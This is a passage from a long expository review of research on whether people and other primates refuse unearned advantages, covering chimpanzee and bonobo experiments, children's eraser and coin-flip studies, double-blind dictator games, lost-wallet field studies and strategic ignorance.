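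Sincere feelings may protect a reputation better than calculation does. Suppose a woman could secretly take $10, with a 2 per cent chance that a friend would find out and end a friendship she values at $1,000. The expected loss is $20, so taking the money is a mistake, but she will take it if she wrongly believes that nobody can find out. If she would feel too guilty to take it, she doesn't have to estimate the risk. Sperber and Baumard (2012), in *Moral reputation*, suggest that obeying genuine moral motives may be the best way to earn a good name. They also think that a separate concern for reputation probably evolved, because a good name may be "too important to be entrusted just to one's moral sense".

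Shaw's evolutionary explanation gives sincerity a smaller role. As ProSocial World's *Fairness. What It Is, What It Isn’t* (2014) describes it, open favouritism alarms people outside the alliance and invites others to condemn it, so it may be best to treat people equally in public and build alliances in private. Such a history could have produced a feeling that is much stronger when others are watching, even in people who never consciously think about their reputation.

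We therefore cannot predict what someone will do in private from the aversion's evolutionary origin in reputation. We can predict it if she consciously refuses an advantage only to impress others, because she then has no reason to refuse it once she is sure that nobody will ever know.

### What each account predicts in private

The table shows what each account predicts for someone who could take an unearned advantage unobserved. It separates the wish to look fair to others from the wish to look fair to oneself.

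| Why she refuses an advantage | What she does when nobody can observe her | What else should affect her choice |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes being ahead | Refuses as often as in public | The size of the gap and the cost of closing it |
| She feels guilty toward a person | Refuses if she thinks that taking it would wrong someone | Her responsibility and what the other person expects |
| She has learned a local rule | Refuses if she has made the rule her own | Where she grew up and how people around her behave |
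| She wants to look fair to others | Takes it | Whether anyone could trace the choice to her |
| She wants to look fair to herself | Refuses unless she has an excuse | Whether she can explain the advantage away |

Most people probably have several of these motives. In Andreoni and Bernheim's model, giving doesn't improve a dictator's image when nobody can observe her, but she still has her own concern for fairness, t. If t is high enough, she gives something, though less than half. In the model, privacy therefore reduces fairness but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

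Privacy can weaken guilt as well. If the other person doesn't know there is any money to divide, she expects nothing, so Eⱼ in the formula for guilt aversion is zero and someone who keeps all the money doesn't let her down. To isolate the wish to look fair, an experimenter has to hide who made the choice without changing what the other person expects to receive.

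## Whether other primates refuse the better share

Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives, and no adult teaches them that shares should be equal. If they also refused the larger share, the aversion would probably be an old part of primate social behaviour and not just a rule that some human societies pass on. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Young children, but not chimpanzees, are averse to disadvantageous and advantageous inequities*, note that if apes lack the aversion, it would seem to be unique to humans, and how children acquire it would remain an open question. It could have evolved after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, or children could learn it from the people around them. Finding the aversion in apes would therefore tell us more than not finding it.

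Researchers have mostly studied animals that get less than a partner. The evidence that any animal refuses the better share comes largely from one experiment with 16 chimpanzees.

### Why giving up an advantage could pay

An animal that works with unrelated partners benefits from noticing when it gets less than they do, because it can then protest or look for a better partner. In their 2014 review, *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness*, Brosnan and de Waal argue that an animal that gets more may do better to even things up before its partner objects, because it may lose the partner's help if the partner resents the difference.

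Suppose a partnership will bring a chimpanzee another 50 pieces of fruit. Taking four extra pieces today makes the partner 10 per cent more likely to leave, which is an expected loss of five pieces, so the chimpanzee gains more in the long run by leaving the four alone. But if the partner has nowhere else to go, the risk is close to zero and the chimpanzee has no such reason to hold back.

Brosnan and de Waal conclude that fairness evolved to keep cooperation going rather than for its own sake. They expect few species to give up an advantage, because an animal would have to foresee its partner's reaction and resist food right in front of it.

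### Trading tokens for food

Most of the evidence comes from the token-exchange task. An experimenter gives an animal a token, such as a piece of plastic pipe, and holds out her hand. If the animal returns the token, it gets some food. Two animals take turns, and the experimenter can reward them differently for returning the token. An animal can refuse by ignoring the token, keeping it or rejecting the food. In the first such experiment, published in 2003, some capuchin monkeys threw away their cucumber when a partner was getting grapes.

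In this task, unlike in the Inequity Game, a refusal affects only the animal that refuses. A chimpanzee that turns down a grape gets nothing while its partner still gets a carrot, so refusing puts it behind instead of ahead. This makes the refusal even harder to explain with the Fehr–Schmidt formula than a child's refusal of a 4–1 split. If a grape is worth two carrots, the chimpanzee's payoff is 2 − β for accepting and −α for refusing. Even a chimpanzee with no envy (α = 0) would need a guilt coefficient (β) above 2 to refuse.

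### Chimpanzees that gave up a grape

In *Mechanisms Underlying the Response to Inequitable Outcomes in Chimpanzees, Pan Troglodytes*, Brosnan, Talbot and colleagues (2010) tested 16 adult chimpanzees, ten male and six female, at a research centre in Bastrop, Texas. They paired each chimpanzee with a group mate of the same sex, and the two shared a den during the test. All 16 preferred grapes to carrots but would eat carrots when there was nothing else.

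Each chimpanzee had 50 chances to earn a grape while its partner earned a carrot, and 50 while its partner also earned a grape. The chimpanzees refused more often when their partner got a carrot (p = 0.008 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the animals by how much their behaviour changed). Fourteen of the 16 changed how often they refused, and those that refused more accounted for 95 of the 105 possible rank points, so the change was fairly consistent across animals. The paper gives no refusal rates for this comparison, so the size of the change is unclear.

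Brosnan and colleagues had not expected this result. In *How primates (including us!) respond to inequity*, Brosnan (2008) had written that neither of the primate species studied behaved differently when favoured. The 2010 paper also reports more than twenty other statistical comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one surprising difference would appear by chance.

WVTF's *Why do you care about fairness?* (2014) describes chimpanzees sometimes throwing away their grape, but only two of the 16 ever refused a grape when they had to exchange a token for it. Most refusals were refusals to exchange the token, which a chimpanzee may keep for reasons unrelated to its advantage. Males often stopped exchanging when they got carrots and their partner got grapes, which may have distracted the partner or led it to copy them. When the experimenter handed out the food without an exchange,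 one chimpanzee refused a grape four times and the others never did.

### Attempts to find it again

None of the later experiments described here clearly replicated the finding. The review *Inequity aversion in dogs* treats it as an exception among animals. In a later review, Brosnan calls the evidence that apes respond to getting more than a partner "limited".

Ulber and colleagues ran the test closest to the Inequity Game, with nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. A chimpanzee and a partner pulled a rope together, and cherry tomatoes dropped into two cups. The experimenter secretly controlled how many fell into each. The chimpanzee could then pull a strap to bring both cups within reach, or leave it alone for a minute, in which case neither animal got anything.

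The chimpanzees did not object to getting five tomatoes while their partner got one. They objected to getting one when five were on the other side, mostly by begging or trying to take more, but they did this just as much when no partner was there. Ulber and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees simply wanted more food.

They also tested 64 children aged three and four on a similar machine, with a hand puppet as the partner. The children objected more often to a 5–1 split in their favour than to an equal one, but only when the puppet was there. But Ulber and colleagues counted sharing as an objection in children, while in chimpanzees they counted only refusing, asking for more or taking more. Children rejected only about 4 per cent of all splits that gave them five sweets. The two species may therefore differ less in their willingness to refuse an advantage than the paper's title suggests.

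*When given the opportunity, chimpanzees maximize personal gain* (Hopper, Lambeth and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which 16 chimpanzees at the Bastrop centre learned that they could get a grape instead of celery by passing a token through a small picture frame on the cage mesh. They then used the frame whenever they had been getting celery, whether their partner had been getting celery or grapes.

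This fits the view that chimpanzees want the best food they can get, but it does not strictly test whether they would refuse an advantage. The partner had a frame too, so a chimpanzee that traded for better food did not necessarily end up with better food than its partner. Hopper and colleagues also found that the chimpanzees used the frame more when their partner did, even when using it could not improve their reward. Such copying makes it more plausible that some chimpanzees in the 2010 experiment stopped exchanging tokens because their partners had stopped.

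Capuchins have given little sign of refusing an advantage either. McAuliffe, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Capuchin monkeys, Cebus apella, show no evidence for inequity aversion*, gave them a task closely modelled on the human experiments. The monkeys' choices depended only on the food they were offered themselves, whether or not they had a partner. In their table of studies, Brosnan and de Waal list one pulling experiment in which capuchins responded to getting more, but in their text they write that only chimpanzees and humans have shown this response. The table lists negative results for orangutans, rhesus macaques, squirrel monkeys, owl monkeys, marmosets and tamarins.

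*Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier token-exchange experiment in which bonobos got food that was worse than, equal to or better than their partner's. They refused more when they got the worse food. Japanese macaques reacted similarly after working together for food. *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game* reports that they showed more stress and aggression after getting less than their partner than after an equal split, but not after getting more.

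### The dispute over getting less

Researchers also disagree about whether animals mind getting less than a partner. The main rival explanation for their refusals is disappointment. A monkey that sees the experimenter pick up a grape may find cucumber less appealing, whoever gets the grape. Experimenters can test this by showing the animals a grape and then giving it to nobody. An animal that compares itself with its partner should refuse the cucumber more often when the partner gets the grape, while a disappointed one should refuse just as often either way.

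*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Ritov, Völter and colleagues, pooled the original data from 23 studies, covering 18 species, 302 animals and 60,430 observations. The odds of a refusal were about 29 per cent higher when a partner got better treatment, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). The odds were about 67 per cent higher when the animals saw a better food, whether or not a partner got it, and this increase was statistically significant. When the animals saw better food, giving it to a partner made almost no further difference to the odds of refusal.

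The results fit disappointment better than a dislike of getting less, but they do not rule out a modest effect of the partner, because the data in that last comparison are compatible with anything from a 32 per cent fall in the odds to a 41 per cent rise. The effect of disappointment was also not statistically clear for chimpanzees alone or capuchins alone. Ritov and colleagues could not get the data from some studies and left out experiments in which animals worked together. Schweinfurth and Call (2021) reviewed the capuchin experiments and found mixed evidence. Vale, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Female squirrel monkeys’ (Saimiri boliviensis) responses to inequity in a group context*, found that monkeys refused both when they got less than their group and when the whole group got less than it expected, so they could not easily separate the two explanations.

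Primates might also be disappointed in the person handing out the food. Radovanović and colleagues describe an experiment in which chimpanzees refused food more often when a person gave it out than when a machine did, whether or not a partner was present. The chimpanzees may have felt that the person could have treated them better. Comparison with a partner cannot explain the difference, because it appeared even without one.

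Radovanović and colleagues then tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. In the token-exchange task, the bonobos refused more often when they got carrot or apple and their partner got grapes, though there were only 57 refusals in 1,138 trials. In a second experiment, people and machines gave out the food. The researchers conclude that disappointment with a person could not explain the bonobos' reactions, but that the second experiment's results were only partly consistent with a dislike of inequality. The Max Planck Society's *Bonobos react negatively to inequity* (2025) adds that close relationships made the bonobos more tolerant of unequal treatment.

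Neither the meta-analysis nor the bonobo study tests whether animals refuse the better share. The meta-analysis, by Ritov and colleagues, included only trials in which the animal got the less valuable food, and the six bonobos made their choices only when they got the same as their partner or less. Disappointment cannot explain why a chimpanzee would refuse a grape, since there was no better food to hope for.

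The dispute matters for Brosnan and de Waal's argument because an animal has no resentment to prevent if its partner doesn't mind getting less. They suggest that animals that cannot easily change partners should protest less, and point out that marmosets and tamarins accepted the smaller reward. But Ritov and colleagues' list includes an experiment in which marmosets objected. The male chimpanzees in Bastrop also refused carrots when their partners got grapes, although their groups had been stable for more than 30 years.

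Animals that don't mind an experimenter favouring their partner may still react when the partner takes too much. Brosnan and de Waal describe an experiment in which pairs of capuchins had to work together for unequal rewards. Pairs that took turns getting the better reward were almost three times as likely to cooperate successfully as pairs that did not. This supports the idea that sharing an advantage helps cooperation, though the monkeys shared it by taking turns rather than by throwing food away.

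### Fear of the partner

Brosnan and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees in Bastrop may have refused the better food because they feared retaliation for taking it in front of their partners. Brosnan told WVTF that the most likely cause was either "fear of retribution" or a general discomfort at being around an individual who was getting less.

Fear is plausible because the partners were in the same den and could reach each other. If it was the main reason, lower-ranking chimpanzees should have refused grapes more often, since they had more to fear. The higher-ranking member of each pair tended to refuse more overall, but that count covers every condition and includes many refusals of carrots, so it is a poor guide to why chimpanzees gave up grapes.

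The Leipzig chimpanzees had reason to be afraid too. Their partners were two high-ranking males, who forced them to share five times after receiving less. Four of those cases involved the two youngest chimpanzees. Yet the chimpanzees did not refuse 5–1 splits more often than equal ones, so a powerful partner does not always make chimpanzees give up an advantage. Fear may affect what they do with food once they have it. Ulber and colleagues note that wild chimpanzees who share food may only be trying to stop others from harassing them.

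In an ultimatum game that Brosnan and de Waal describe, chimpanzees also chose an equal split of food more often when a partner could block the deal than when the partner had no say. The chimpanzee chose between a token for an equal split and one for a selfish split, and a partner who could block the deal had to pass the token to the experimenter before either could eat. No partner refused, though some spat water or hit the partition after a selfish choice. Two other ultimatum experiments did not find that chimpanzees made fair offers, and in one the chimpanzees shared as little as possible.

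These chimpanzees were more generous when their partner had a veto. At mealtimes, keepers in Bastrop give dominant chimpanzees extra treats for not stealing food from subordinates. Both the veto and the treats are external restraints, which can work even if a chimpanzee feels no unease about having more.

If chimpanzees refuse a grape only because they fear retaliation, they should take it when the partner cannot see it, cannot reach them or is too weak to fight back. Brosnan and de Waal's argument implies something similar, because it depends on chimpanzees anticipating the partner's reaction, although a response that evolved to prevent resentment could persist without that anticipation. An experimenter could test this by letting a chimpanzee see its partner's carrot while hiding the grape from the partner. If the chimpanzee still refused the grape, its behavior would be closer to restraint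 that does not depend on being seen. The 2010 experiment could not test for such restraint because both animals could see all the food.

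## What people do when no one can see them

In studies of people, researchers have hidden choices from the person who loses by them, from the experimenter, or from both. People who dislike being ahead should still hold back in private, while those who only want to look fair should take more. Among both children and adults, many take more in private, but some still hold back.

### The spare eraser

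Shaw and colleagues offered each of 60 children aged six to eight a spare eraser. In the open version, the child and an absent child each had two erasers, in plain view on envelopes labelled with their names. The experimenter fetched a fifth eraser from another room and asked whether to give it to the child or throw it away. Sixteen of 20 children told her to throw it away.

Another 20 children could take the spare eraser and still look fair. Each started with one eraser in a closed envelope, while the absent child had two. When the experimenter left the room, an assistant came in, gave the child a second eraser and said not to tell. The two children now had the same number, but the experimenter believed that the child in the room had one fewer. When she offered that child the spare eraser, only five of the 20 (25 per cent) had her throw it away.

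Besides hiding the choice, this version made it awkward to refuse the spare eraser. As far as the experimenter knew, the spare would even things up, so a child who turned it down would have looked odd and might have had to explain why. The children may also have worried about exposing what the assistant had done. To check this, Shaw and colleagues had the assistant slip the extra eraser to the absent child instead, and 60 per cent of a third group then threw the spare away rather than give it to that child. This check is confounded, though, because giving the spare away would have left them with less than the other child, which most children of this age dislike anyway.

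A second experiment had no assistant. The experimenter put two erasers in each envelope, out of sight, and asked the same question about a fifth. A child who took it could hope that the experimenter had lost count, or claim to have lost count too. Nine of 20 children (45 per cent) had it thrown away, compared with 17 of 20 (85 per cent) when the erasers were in view. The children who couldn't see the erasers probably remembered how many there were, because when both envelopes belonged to absent children, 80 per cent of another group had the fifth eraser thrown away.

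These groups were small. If nine of 20 children hold back, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23 to 68 per cent.

Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, repeated a version of the open task with 120 Finnish children aged four to eight. The six- to eight-year-olds again preferred to throw the eraser away, and so did the five-year-olds. But an adult asked each child the question face to face, so the replication did not test what they would have done unseen. In a second task, the children divided five erasers among themselves, a sibling, a friend and a stranger. Antfolk and colleagues found no support for the idea that the aversion evolved to benefit relatives or people who could return the favour, and suggested signalling and social norms as topics for future research.

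### A coin behind a screen

In their third experiment, Shaw and colleagues gave 566 Italian children aged six to eleven a way to cheat that nobody could detect. Each child had to assign a coloured highlighter pencil and an ordinary pencil, one to herself and one to another child. She could take the one she liked better, or flip a coin behind a screen and write down the result. Thirty-seven per cent of the six- to eight-year-olds and 53 per cent of the nine- to eleven-year-olds chose the coin.

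Among the children who flipped, 62.2 per cent reported winning the highlighter. A fair coin would have given it to about 50 per cent. If all the real winners told the truth, the extra 12.2 points came from losers, so about a quarter of the losers lied. The other three-quarters wrote down that they had lost and went without the highlighter. The children who flipped may have been more honest than average, since they had chosen a fair procedure over simply taking the prize.

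Older children were 16 percentage points more likely to use the fair procedure, flipping the coin, but they were no more honest about the result. Among those who flipped, 63.0 per cent of the older children reported a win, compared with 60.7 per cent of the younger ones. Nearly 90 per cent of the children who didn't flip took the highlighter, the better prize. Overall, the share of children who ended up with it fell only from about 79 per cent in the younger group to about 75 per cent in the older one.

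Shaw and colleagues think older children chose the coin partly to look fair to the experimenter. They acknowledge that some children may instead have meant to obey the coin and changed their minds once they were alone. Batson, Thompson and Chen had earlier found similar behaviour in adults who had to assign a good task and a bad task. Half took the good task. The rest flipped a coin in private, and most reported a result that gave them the good task.

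### Refusing four sweets in private

A child who refuses a 4–1 split leaves someone else worse off for the sake of equality, which neither the spare eraser nor the coin required. *Costly fairness in children is influenced by who is watching* (McAuliffe, Blake and Warneken, 2020) used the Inequity Game itself to test 212 pairs of children aged six to nine. Some deciders chose in public, some without the other child knowing, and some in private.

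The table shows the refusal rates that the statistical model in the published supplement implies for a typical girl who began with the equal offers.

| Age and offer | Public | Other child unaware | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7, offered 4–1 | 31% | 19% | 12% |
| 6–7, offered 1–1 | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| 8–9, offered 4–1 | 55% | 39% | 33% |
| 8–9, offered 1–1 | 5% | 6% | 12% |

Eight- and nine-year-olds refused unequal offers more often than equal ones, by about 50 percentage points in public, 33 when the other child was unaware and 21 in private. Roughly two-fifths of the aversion therefore remained in private. Six- and seven-year-olds showed less aversion even in public, and little once the other child didn't know. Each group had only 32 to 41 children, so the exact figures could easily shift.

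Keeping the other child unaware clearly reduced the aversion. Making the choice private reduced it a little further, but that additional drop could have been due to chance. The children seem to have cared most about whether the child who would lose out knew what they had done.

A second experiment, with 134 pairs of eight- and nine-year-olds, supports the same conclusion. It compared choices made in public, choices hidden from the other child and choices made with a peer audience. In the model's estimates, a typical girl refuses 4–1 offers 47 per cent of the time in public, 41 per cent when the other child is unaware and 32 per cent with the peer audience. The peer audience did not make children fairer, which counts against the idea that they want to impress anyone who is watching. The differences between conditions seem to have come mainly from the girls. The estimates for boys were 30 to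 34 per cent in all three conditions, although the comparison between girls and boys is very imprecise.

A child may refuse the larger share for several reasons that depend on the other child knowing about the choice. She may want that child to like her, or fear an angry reaction. She may also feel that taking four sweets in front of someone who gets one is an insult, as Engelmann and Tomasello's account of equal respect would suggest, but not if the other child is unaware of the advantage. Hiding the choice removes all these reasons. The refusals that disappear when it is hidden therefore depended on the other child's knowledge, but they were not necessarily attempts to look good.

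### Younger children and other kinds of fairness

Children adjust to an audience well before they begin to refuse the larger share. In *Young Children Are More Generous When Others Are Aware of Their Actions*, Leimgruber, Shaw and colleagues (2012) let 32 five-year-olds decide whether a classmate got one sticker or four. The decider got the same number of stickers either way. In some rounds the stickers were in clear containers, and in others only the decider could see inside. For half of the deciders, a screen also blocked the classmate's view. The children were consistently generous only when the classmate could see both options.

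Leimgruber and colleagues conclude that children this young respond to what others can see, but without reasoning about it. If so, children may start to care how they look to others before the refusals begin at about eight.

The difference between public and private behaviour may grow with age. Robbins, in *Emerging Care for Reputation by 3- to 7-year-olds*, had children divide valuable coins between themselves and an experimenter. Older children, more than younger ones, favoured themselves less in public than in private. But when Olivier, McCall and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural (in)justice in children*, asked six- to eight-year-olds to choose a spinner to decide whether a prize went to a child in their own colour group or in another, the children tended to choose spinners that favoured their own group, and did so only slightly more in private. Children may not think it looks bad to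 favour their own side.

### Hiding adults from the experimenter

In most dictator games the players never learn who their partners are. Fehr and Charness write that one-shot experiments with anonymous players can "rule out" concerns about reputation and future benefits "with certainty". But the experimenter can usually still see who gave what.

In *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1994) used a double-blind procedure to hide each student's choice even from the researchers. They filled twelve envelopes with ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper each, and two more with twenty blank slips each. Each student took an envelope to the back of the room, opened it inside a large box, pocketed any ten of the twenty pieces and sealed the other ten in the envelope, so that all the envelopes looked alike from the outside. Another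 student, acting as a monitor, took them to a second room and gave one to each recipient. The researchers could learn only what the group as a whole had given.

Four of 36 dictators (11 per cent) gave $3 or more. In an ordinary version of the game, which kept the players anonymous to each other but not to the researchers, about 20 per cent gave at least $4. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that an apparent taste for fairness is largely concern about what others, including the experimenter, might think.

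The values that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for the guilt coefficient imply that 40 per cent of people give half in a dictator game, but at most 11 per cent of these students did so in private. Much of what researchers measure as guilt when they can see people's choices may therefore not be guilt.

A few students still sent considerable sums, but all of them came from one university and may have shared its habits (Experimental Economics Center, 2006). *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) reports that people in a later version of the double-blind game shared in about 40 per cent of cases. In laboratory games generally, almost two-thirds of dictators give something, according to *Winking and Mizer (2013) on a Field Experiment with the Dictator Game* (2016). Removing the experimenter seems to stop some people from giving and to leave others giving small amounts.

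The procedure did more than hide dictators' choices. Because two of the envelopes held only blank paper, a recipient who found no money could not know whether there had ever been any. The elaborate secrecy may also have led dictators to think the researchers expected them to keep the money. If so, the experiment understates how many people would share in ordinary private situations.

### Chips at a bus stop

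People in a laboratory know that someone is studying them, however careful the procedure. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer avoided this problem in an experiment published in 2013, which Robert Kurzban describes in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?*. A researcher posing as a traveller approached people waiting alone at bus stops in Las Vegas, said he was late for a ride to the airport and offered them $20 in casino chips. They could have shared the chips with a second researcher, who stood nearby, apparently busy with a phone call, but nobody did.

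This is what we would expect if dictators in the laboratory share only because they know that researchers are watching. However, Guido Biele, commenting on Decision Science News, objected that a laboratory game introduces the other player and makes it clear that the money can be shared. At the bus stop, the possible recipient was a random stranger who had no part in the exchange. Winking and Mizer's own comparison group had much clearer instructions. People at similar bus stops agreed to take part in a study and received one envelope marked KEEP and another marked GIVE, according to Winking and Mizer's description, quoted in the LessWrong post *Are all dictator game results artifacts*.

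The objection seems right to me as a matter of what people were likely to notice, but it cuts both ways.

In everyday life, people are seldom prompted to share unearned advantages. Someone who shares only when prompted will therefore keep most of what luck brings her. Winking and Mizer's participants weren't alone at the bus stop, since the stranger was standing there, but they didn't know they were in a study, and nothing suggested that the stranger had a claim to the chips.

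### Money that belongs to someone else

People hold back much more when the money has an owner. Stoop (2012), in *From the Lab to the Field*, put transparent envelopes through the letterboxes of 40 households in the Dutch city of Tilburg. Each contained two €5 notes and a card thanking a university volunteer, whose name and address were on the front. A postmark made each envelope look like misdelivered mail. About half the households returned it, which meant giving up €10 and either walking to the volunteer's address or finding a postbox.

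Stoop also gave such envelopes to three other groups who knew they were in a study: students in a laboratory, residents in a laboratory and residents who read the instructions at home. All had to post or deliver the envelope themselves. Return rates were similar in all four groups, so Stoop concludes that scrutiny had no effect. But the people in the study groups knew that nobody could link an envelope to them, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have returned the money under observation. With 40 people in each group, it could also have missed a sizeable difference.

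In a later, larger experiment, Stoop, James Andreoni and Nikos Nikiforakis misdelivered envelopes to rich and poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households returned more of them. But after accounting for the pressures of poverty and how much the money was worth to each household, the economists found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others.

*Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), by Alain Cohn and colleagues, reports the largest test of this kind. Research assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels, museums and other institutions in 40 countries, saying they had found them in the street. Each wallet was a transparent case with a name and email address inside. Employees contacted the owner 40 per cent of the time when the wallet held no money and 51 per cent of the time when it held the equivalent of about $13. In the three countries where the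 researchers also tried about $94, the rate rose to 72 per cent.

Someone had just handed these employees the wallet, so they were not entirely unobserved. Still, a selfish person who feared no consequences would have kept the fuller wallets more often. Cohn and colleagues think that people don't want to see themselves as thieves, and that keeping more money feels more like theft.

But returning a wallet is different from refusing an advantage. The money in a wallet already belongs to somebody, and most people learned as children that keeping it is wrong. An unearned advantage is often more like the casino chips, which belonged to whoever accepted them. The person who has it may have broken no rule and taken nothing that was clearly someone else's.

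### Suspicion and habit

People who hold back in private may still think they could be found out. Shaw and colleagues raise this possibility about their own experiments, where a child behind a screen may suspect that the experimenter can check the coin. Such suspicion could explain part of the restraint in any laboratory. It explains the envelopes in Tilburg less convincingly, because the households didn't know about the experiment and a sender would not normally know where a lost letter had gone. If a householder put the chance of discovery at one in a thousand, fear alone would justify returning €10 only if being found out were worse for her than losing €10,000.

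A second explanation is that people carry habits formed in public into private. Someone who has shared fairly in front of others for years may keep doing so without considering whether anyone can see. Shaw and colleagues also cite the idea that people evolved to err on the side of caution by treating apparently private choices as if others might find out. In both cases, the restraint originally came from other people's reactions but persists when they are absent.

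A habit like this would still restrain people from within. But if fairness is a habit that other people's approval sustains, it should weaken in someone who repeatedly takes more in private and never suffers for it. The experiments described here can't show whether that happens over years, because each observed people only once, soon after they left other people's sight.

### Pictures of eyes

If people automatically behave as though someone might be watching, even a faint hint of an observer should affect them. Researchers have tested this with pictures of eyes. In a 2006 experiment, Melissa Bateson and colleagues put up a new picture each week, of either eyes or flowers, above an honesty box for tea and coffee in a university common room. For each litre of milk used, people paid nearly three times as much in weeks with eyes as in weeks with flowers.

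Leimgruber and colleagues noted in 2012 that findings about pictures of eyes were already mixed. In *Artificial Surveillance Cues Do Not Increase Generosity* (2017), Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled the experiments on giving in two meta-analyses and found that the pictures did not reliably increase either the amount people gave or the chance that they gave anything. But when Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox pooled 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour such as littering and theft in a 2019 meta-analysis, they found that pictures of eyes reduced it by about a third.

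Pictures of eyes may therefore remind people to follow rules without making them more generous. That would fit the contrast between lost property, which many people return, and windfalls, which few share. The results for giving also count somewhat against the idea that people's minds are quick to assume an observer. Most people seem to treat a picture as something that can't find out what they did. The experiments with erasers, sweets and double-blind envelopes suggest that people do respond to real observers.

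### How much restraint survives

The last column divides the figure for behaviour in private by the one for behaviour in front of others, which gives a rough measure of how much restraint depends on being seen.

| Test | Held back when observed | Held back when hidden | Proportion that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare eraser, experimenter misinformed | 80% | 25% | about 0.3 |
| Spare eraser, closed envelopes | 85% | 45% | about 0.5 |
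| 4–1 sweets at ages 8–9, compared with equal offers | 50 points | 21 points | about 0.4 |
| Any gift in a dictator game | almost two-thirds | about 40% | about 0.6 |

The last row compares different experiments and counts even very small gifts, so it probably overstates what survives.

The eraser experiments also allow a guess at how many children hold back even when no one can tell. If every child who holds back in private would also do so in public, then 25 to 45 per cent of these children hold back whether or not the experimenter can tell, 40 to 55 per cent hold back only when she can, and 15 to 20 per cent take the eraser either way. Different children took part in each version, so nobody has observed the same child behaving differently in private and in public.

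The share of adults who give up an advantage in private depends heavily on what they have to give up and whose it is. About one in nine of Hoffman and colleagues' students gave away a substantial part of a windfall in private, while about half of the households in Tilburg returned money that belonged to someone else. Neither figure measures how many adults would refuse an advantage if refusing helped nobody. McAuliffe and colleagues tested adults with the Inequity Game, but the players sat facing their partners, so their choices were not private.

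## Whether it survives excuses, high stakes and claims of merit

People still know what they have done when nobody is watching, so the wish to think of themselves as fair may explain some of the restraint they show in private. But if they can keep that self-image by avoiding awkward questions, or by deciding that they deserve what they have, they don't need to give anything up.

### Choosing not to know

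In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment that gave people an excuse of this kind. A dictator chose between option A, which paid her $6, and option B, which paid her $5. In the plain version, A gave the other player $1 and B gave $5. Choosing B cost the dictator $1 and brought the other player $4 more, so in the Fehr–Schmidt formula a guilt coefficient (β) above 0.2 is enough to make her choose it. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74 per cent of dictators chose B.

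In the other version, the dictator knew her own payoffs but not the other player's. The two possibilities in the table were equally likely.

| Option | Dictator gets | Other player gets, if their interests conflict | Other player gets, if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

She could find out which one applied by clicking a button. Clicking was free, and the other player would never learn whether she had done it. Even so, 44 per cent of dictators didn't click, and 86 per cent of those took the $6. Among all dictators whose interests conflicted with the other player's, only 37 per cent chose B, half the share in the plain version. Dana, Weber and Kuang called this opportunity to avoid a moral demand "moral wiggle room".

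A dislike of being ahead can't explain why fair-minded people didn't click to see whether interests conflicted. A dictator who looks can choose B when interests conflict and A when they agree, which is worth 5.5 − 0.5β to her on average, where β measures how much she dislikes being ahead. Taking A without looking is worth 6 − 3β on average. Looking is better whenever β is above 0.2, which is also when she would choose B in the plain version. So at most 26 per cent of dictators, the share who chose A in the plain version, should have stayed ignorant.

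Some people may have stayed ignorant only to avoid an extra click. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) made looking as easy as not looking by asking dictators to open one of two folders, one of which revealed the other player's payoffs. The procedure was double-blind. Fifty-three per cent still chose not to know, and the share choosing fairly when interests conflicted fell from 78 per cent in the plain version to 22 per cent. Only 54 students took part, though, and half of them were recipients.

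Later research has found a smaller effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments with 6,531 participants. Forty per cent avoided information about how their choices would affect others, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people had the information. The difference in the original experiment was 37 points.

The rate also varies widely. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that between 16 and 73 per cent of participants stayed ignorant in 14 published experiments, and that some researchers, including a group in Norway, found no effect. Much depends on what happens if people do nothing. In an experiment Grossman published in 2014, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose between knowing and not knowing than when ignorance was the default, and fewer still when the information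 would appear unless they declined it. Many people seem to accept ignorance by default but hesitate to ask for it. Outside the laboratory, ignorance usually is the default, as when an investor has to make an effort to find out who loses by her profits.

### How the excuse can work

It is odd that ignorance should protect anyone's self-image, because a person who decides not to look knows that she decided it. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, offer an explanation based on self-signalling, the idea that people judge their own character partly by what they have done. In their model, a person's satisfaction is

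u = a(θW − c) − kI + μE[θ | σ, a].

Here a is 1 if she acts generously and 0 otherwise. Acting generously costs her c and gives the other person W, which may be zero, and θ is how much she cares about that gain. I is 1 if she looks, and k is the cost of looking. The last term is her self-image, where E[θ | σ, a] is how caring she would conclude she is, given what she knew (σ) and what she did (a), and μ is how much that conclusion matters to her.

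Only the most selfish people would knowingly take the extra money at someone else's expense, but many fairly decent people would avoid finding out whether they were doing so. Not looking is therefore weaker evidence of selfishness than looking and taking the money anyway.

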